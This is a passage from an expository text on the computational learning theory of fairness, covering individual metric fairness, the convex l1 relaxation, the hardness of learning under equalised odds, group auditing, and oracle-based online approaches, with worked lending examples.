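For approximate fairness, Rothblum and Yona constructed efficient learners that work with any metric, but they had to measure unfairness differently during training. Standard optimisation methods need the permitted predictors to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted predictors is also permitted. The predictors that satisfy a limit on the number of unfair pairs don't form such a set. Suppose one predictor gives 0 and 1 to the two people in 1 percent of pairs, all at distance 0, and treats every other pair fairly. A second predictor does the same with a different 1 percent. Both are (0.01, 0.1)-fair. If each predictor gives the same number to both people in each of the other's unfair pairs, an equal mixture produces a difference of 0.5 in both sets of pairs, so it treats at least 2 percent of pairs unfairly.

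Their learners instead limit the ℓ1 loss, which is the average over random pairs of

max(0, |h(x) − h(x')| − d(x, x')).

The ℓ1 loss of a mixture of two predictors is at most the same weighted average of their losses, so the linear predictors whose ℓ1 loss is within a given limit form a convex set.

In the running example, the cut-off has an ℓ1 loss of 0.25. Half of the time, two scores lie on opposite sides of 1/2, and the difference in treatment then exceeds the distance between them by 0.5 on average. The same calculation over low, middle and high scores gives about 0.146 for the ramp. The ramp is fairer than the cut-off by this measure, although it treats more pairs unfairly at γ = 0.1.

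A predictor with an ℓ1 loss of at most τ is (τ/γ, γ)-fair for every γ above 0. Each pair that exceeds its limit by more than γ has a loss above γ, so if more than a fraction τ/γ of pairs did this, the average loss would exceed τ. This bound can be loose. For the ramp at γ = 0.5, it is 0.29, while the true fraction of such pairs is 0.

To guarantee (α, γ)-fairness, the learner can therefore keep the ℓ1 loss below αγ. Among the linear predictors whose average violation on the sampled pairs is slightly below αγ, it looks for the one with the lowest training error. It can solve this convex problem in polynomial time.

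However, many acceptable predictors fail the stricter test. If at most a share α' of pairs exceed the distance by more than γ', the ℓ1 loss is at most α' + γ', since violations are never larger than 1. The learner is therefore only guaranteed to compete with predictors for which α' + γ' is at most αγ. These are the (αγ − γ*, γ*)-fair predictors of the relaxed PACF guarantee. With α = γ = 0.1, both α' and γ' must be below 0.01.

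The earlier predictors, which move the numbers a distance b away from the middle, have an ℓ1 loss of b − b² and an error of 0.25 − (b − b²), so lowering the error by some amount raises the ℓ1 loss by the same amount. If the ℓ1 loss can be at most 0.01, the lowest error in this class is 0.24, compared with 0.2025 for the best (0, 0.1)-fair predictor.

### Steeper predictors

Linear predictors change too gradually for some tasks. In the full version of the hidden-counterparts example, the last coordinate is 1/2 for people who would repay and −1/2 for the others. The best linear predictor gives them 3/4 and 1/4, so its error is 25 percent. A logistic predictor,

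h(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−4ℓ⟨w, x⟩)),

can rise more steeply. With a steepness ℓ of 2, the best one has an error of 1.8 percent.

The S-shaped curve makes the fairness constraint non-convex again, even with the ℓ1 loss. Rothblum and Yona avoid this problem with an improper learner. They map people's features into a much larger space, where a linear predictor can closely approximate any logistic predictor with a steepness of at most L, and run the linear learner there.

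The imitation may need very large weights. Their proof allows the squared length of the weight vector to be as large as

B = 6L⁴ + e⁵·(4L/ε)⁹ᴸ,

where ε is the smallest of the accuracy tolerance, ε_α and half of ε_γ. The number of examples in their guarantee grows at least in proportion to B. For L = 3 and ε = 0.1, B is about 2 × 10⁵⁸. The running time is polynomial for any fixed L, but at L = 3, halving ε multiplies B by about 134 million. These are worst-case bounds, and the method may need less in practice, but the guarantee is useless at any realistic sample size.

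Some growth with L is expected, because very steep logistic predictors are almost sharp cut-offs. Finding the most accurate linear cut-off for arbitrary labels is hard even without a fairness condition. Huang and Juba (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that it can be hard even if the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the cut-off is fixed at 0. They assume that no algorithm can quickly solve Learning With Errors, the problem of distinguishing noisy linear equations that share a secret solution from random equations.

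### Equalised odds

The hidden-counterparts problem disappears once fairness is approximate. For equalised odds, however, Woodworth and colleagues proved a hardness result that holds even with a large tolerance for unfairness. Their learner gives each person a score, and the sign of the score determines the decision. They measure error by the hinge loss, a convex substitute for the number of mistakes. The benchmark is the lowest hinge loss of any linear predictor whose decisions satisfy equalised odds. If ε and α are both below 1/8, no efficient learner can always come within ε of this benchmark while keeping its gap in equalised odds at α or less.

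The argument starts from a population in which some linear cut-off misclassifies fewer than 10 percent of people, but no efficient learner can reliably beat a coin flip by a fixed margin. Daniely proved that such populations exist, assuming it is hard to refute certain random systems of parity equations.

These people become group 1, which makes up a sixteenth of a new population. Everyone else is in group 0 and has one of only two descriptions. The labels in group 0 are arranged so that an obvious rule makes mistakes at the same rates as the best cut-off makes in group 1. A learner needs to predict group 0 well to achieve a low hinge loss, and equalised odds then requires similar error rates in group 1. Woodworth and colleagues calculate that an efficient learner of this kind could be adapted to predict group 1 with an error of at most about 46 percent, which contradicts the assumption.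 (Their theorem says that the problem takes exponential time, but the proof establishes only that no polynomial is enough.)

A constant predictor satisfies equalised odds here too, so again only the combination with accuracy is hard. To make it tractable, Woodworth and colleagues propose a weaker condition, equalised correlations. For a score R, group A and label Y, it requires

cov(R, A)·var(Y) = cov(R, Y)·cov(Y, A).

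For linear predictors, the condition is a single linear constraint on the weights. With squared loss, the bank can train the best linear predictor and then correct it, and the result is as accurate as the best linear predictor that meets the condition. For these predictors, the condition is equivalent to equalised odds if features, group and label are jointly Gaussian. In lending, group and label are yes-or-no values, which are not Gaussian, so the condition can hold while error rates differ between groups.

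### Finding the group that is treated unfairly

Checking a finished set of decisions can be just as hard when there are very many groups. Huang and Juba consider statistical parity for every group of people for whom some weighted sum of features is positive. With standard Gaussian features, each group contains exactly half of the population, so the difficulty does not come from small groups. They proved that no efficient auditor can always find a group whose unfairness is even a modest fraction of the worst group's (formally, one over any fixed polynomial in the number of features). An efficient auditor may be unable to distinguish a bank that decides by coin flip, and so treats all these groups alike, from one that favours a secretly chosen half of the population.

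Kim and colleagues face a similar search problem in their version of metric-fairness, which compares averages over chosen sets of pairs. Their learner repeatedly looks for a set that violates the condition and adjusts the predictor to reduce the violation. Checking every set takes too long when the collection is large, but they proved that an efficient agnostic learner for the functions that describe the sets can make the search much faster.

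Without such an assumption, and if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm that meets this condition can guarantee nearly optimal accuracy in general. A constant predictor always meets the condition, so the proof must use the accuracy requirement. It encodes a secret function in the distances and chooses the labels so that an accurate predictor would reveal it. A small constant tolerance does not remove this difficulty, though it does in the hidden-counterparts example.

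### Using an existing solver

Another approach assumes that a fast solver for a simpler learning problem is available and counts how often the algorithm calls it. Such solvers often work well in practice even if the problem is hard in the worst case. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) takes this approach with constraints on pairs of people and tests it on judgments from real users. Its constraints can also require that one person be treated at least as well as another, which a symmetric distance cannot express.

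*Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) applies the approach to people who arrive over T rounds, with auditors who report unfairly treated pairs. Fairness violations grow at most in proportion to T^(3/4), and regret, the excess error over the benchmark, grows at most in proportion to √T. If the learner sees labels only for people it accepts, as a bank does, the bounds rise to T^(5/6) for violations and T^(2/3) for regret. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bounds on violations are about 32,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

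A solver for the ordinary learning problem would not help in the hidden-counterparts example, where the bank already knows the most accurate rule. The algorithm in *Monotone Individual Fairness* doesn't contradict Theorem 6.1, because it keeps violations rare but doesn't rule them out.
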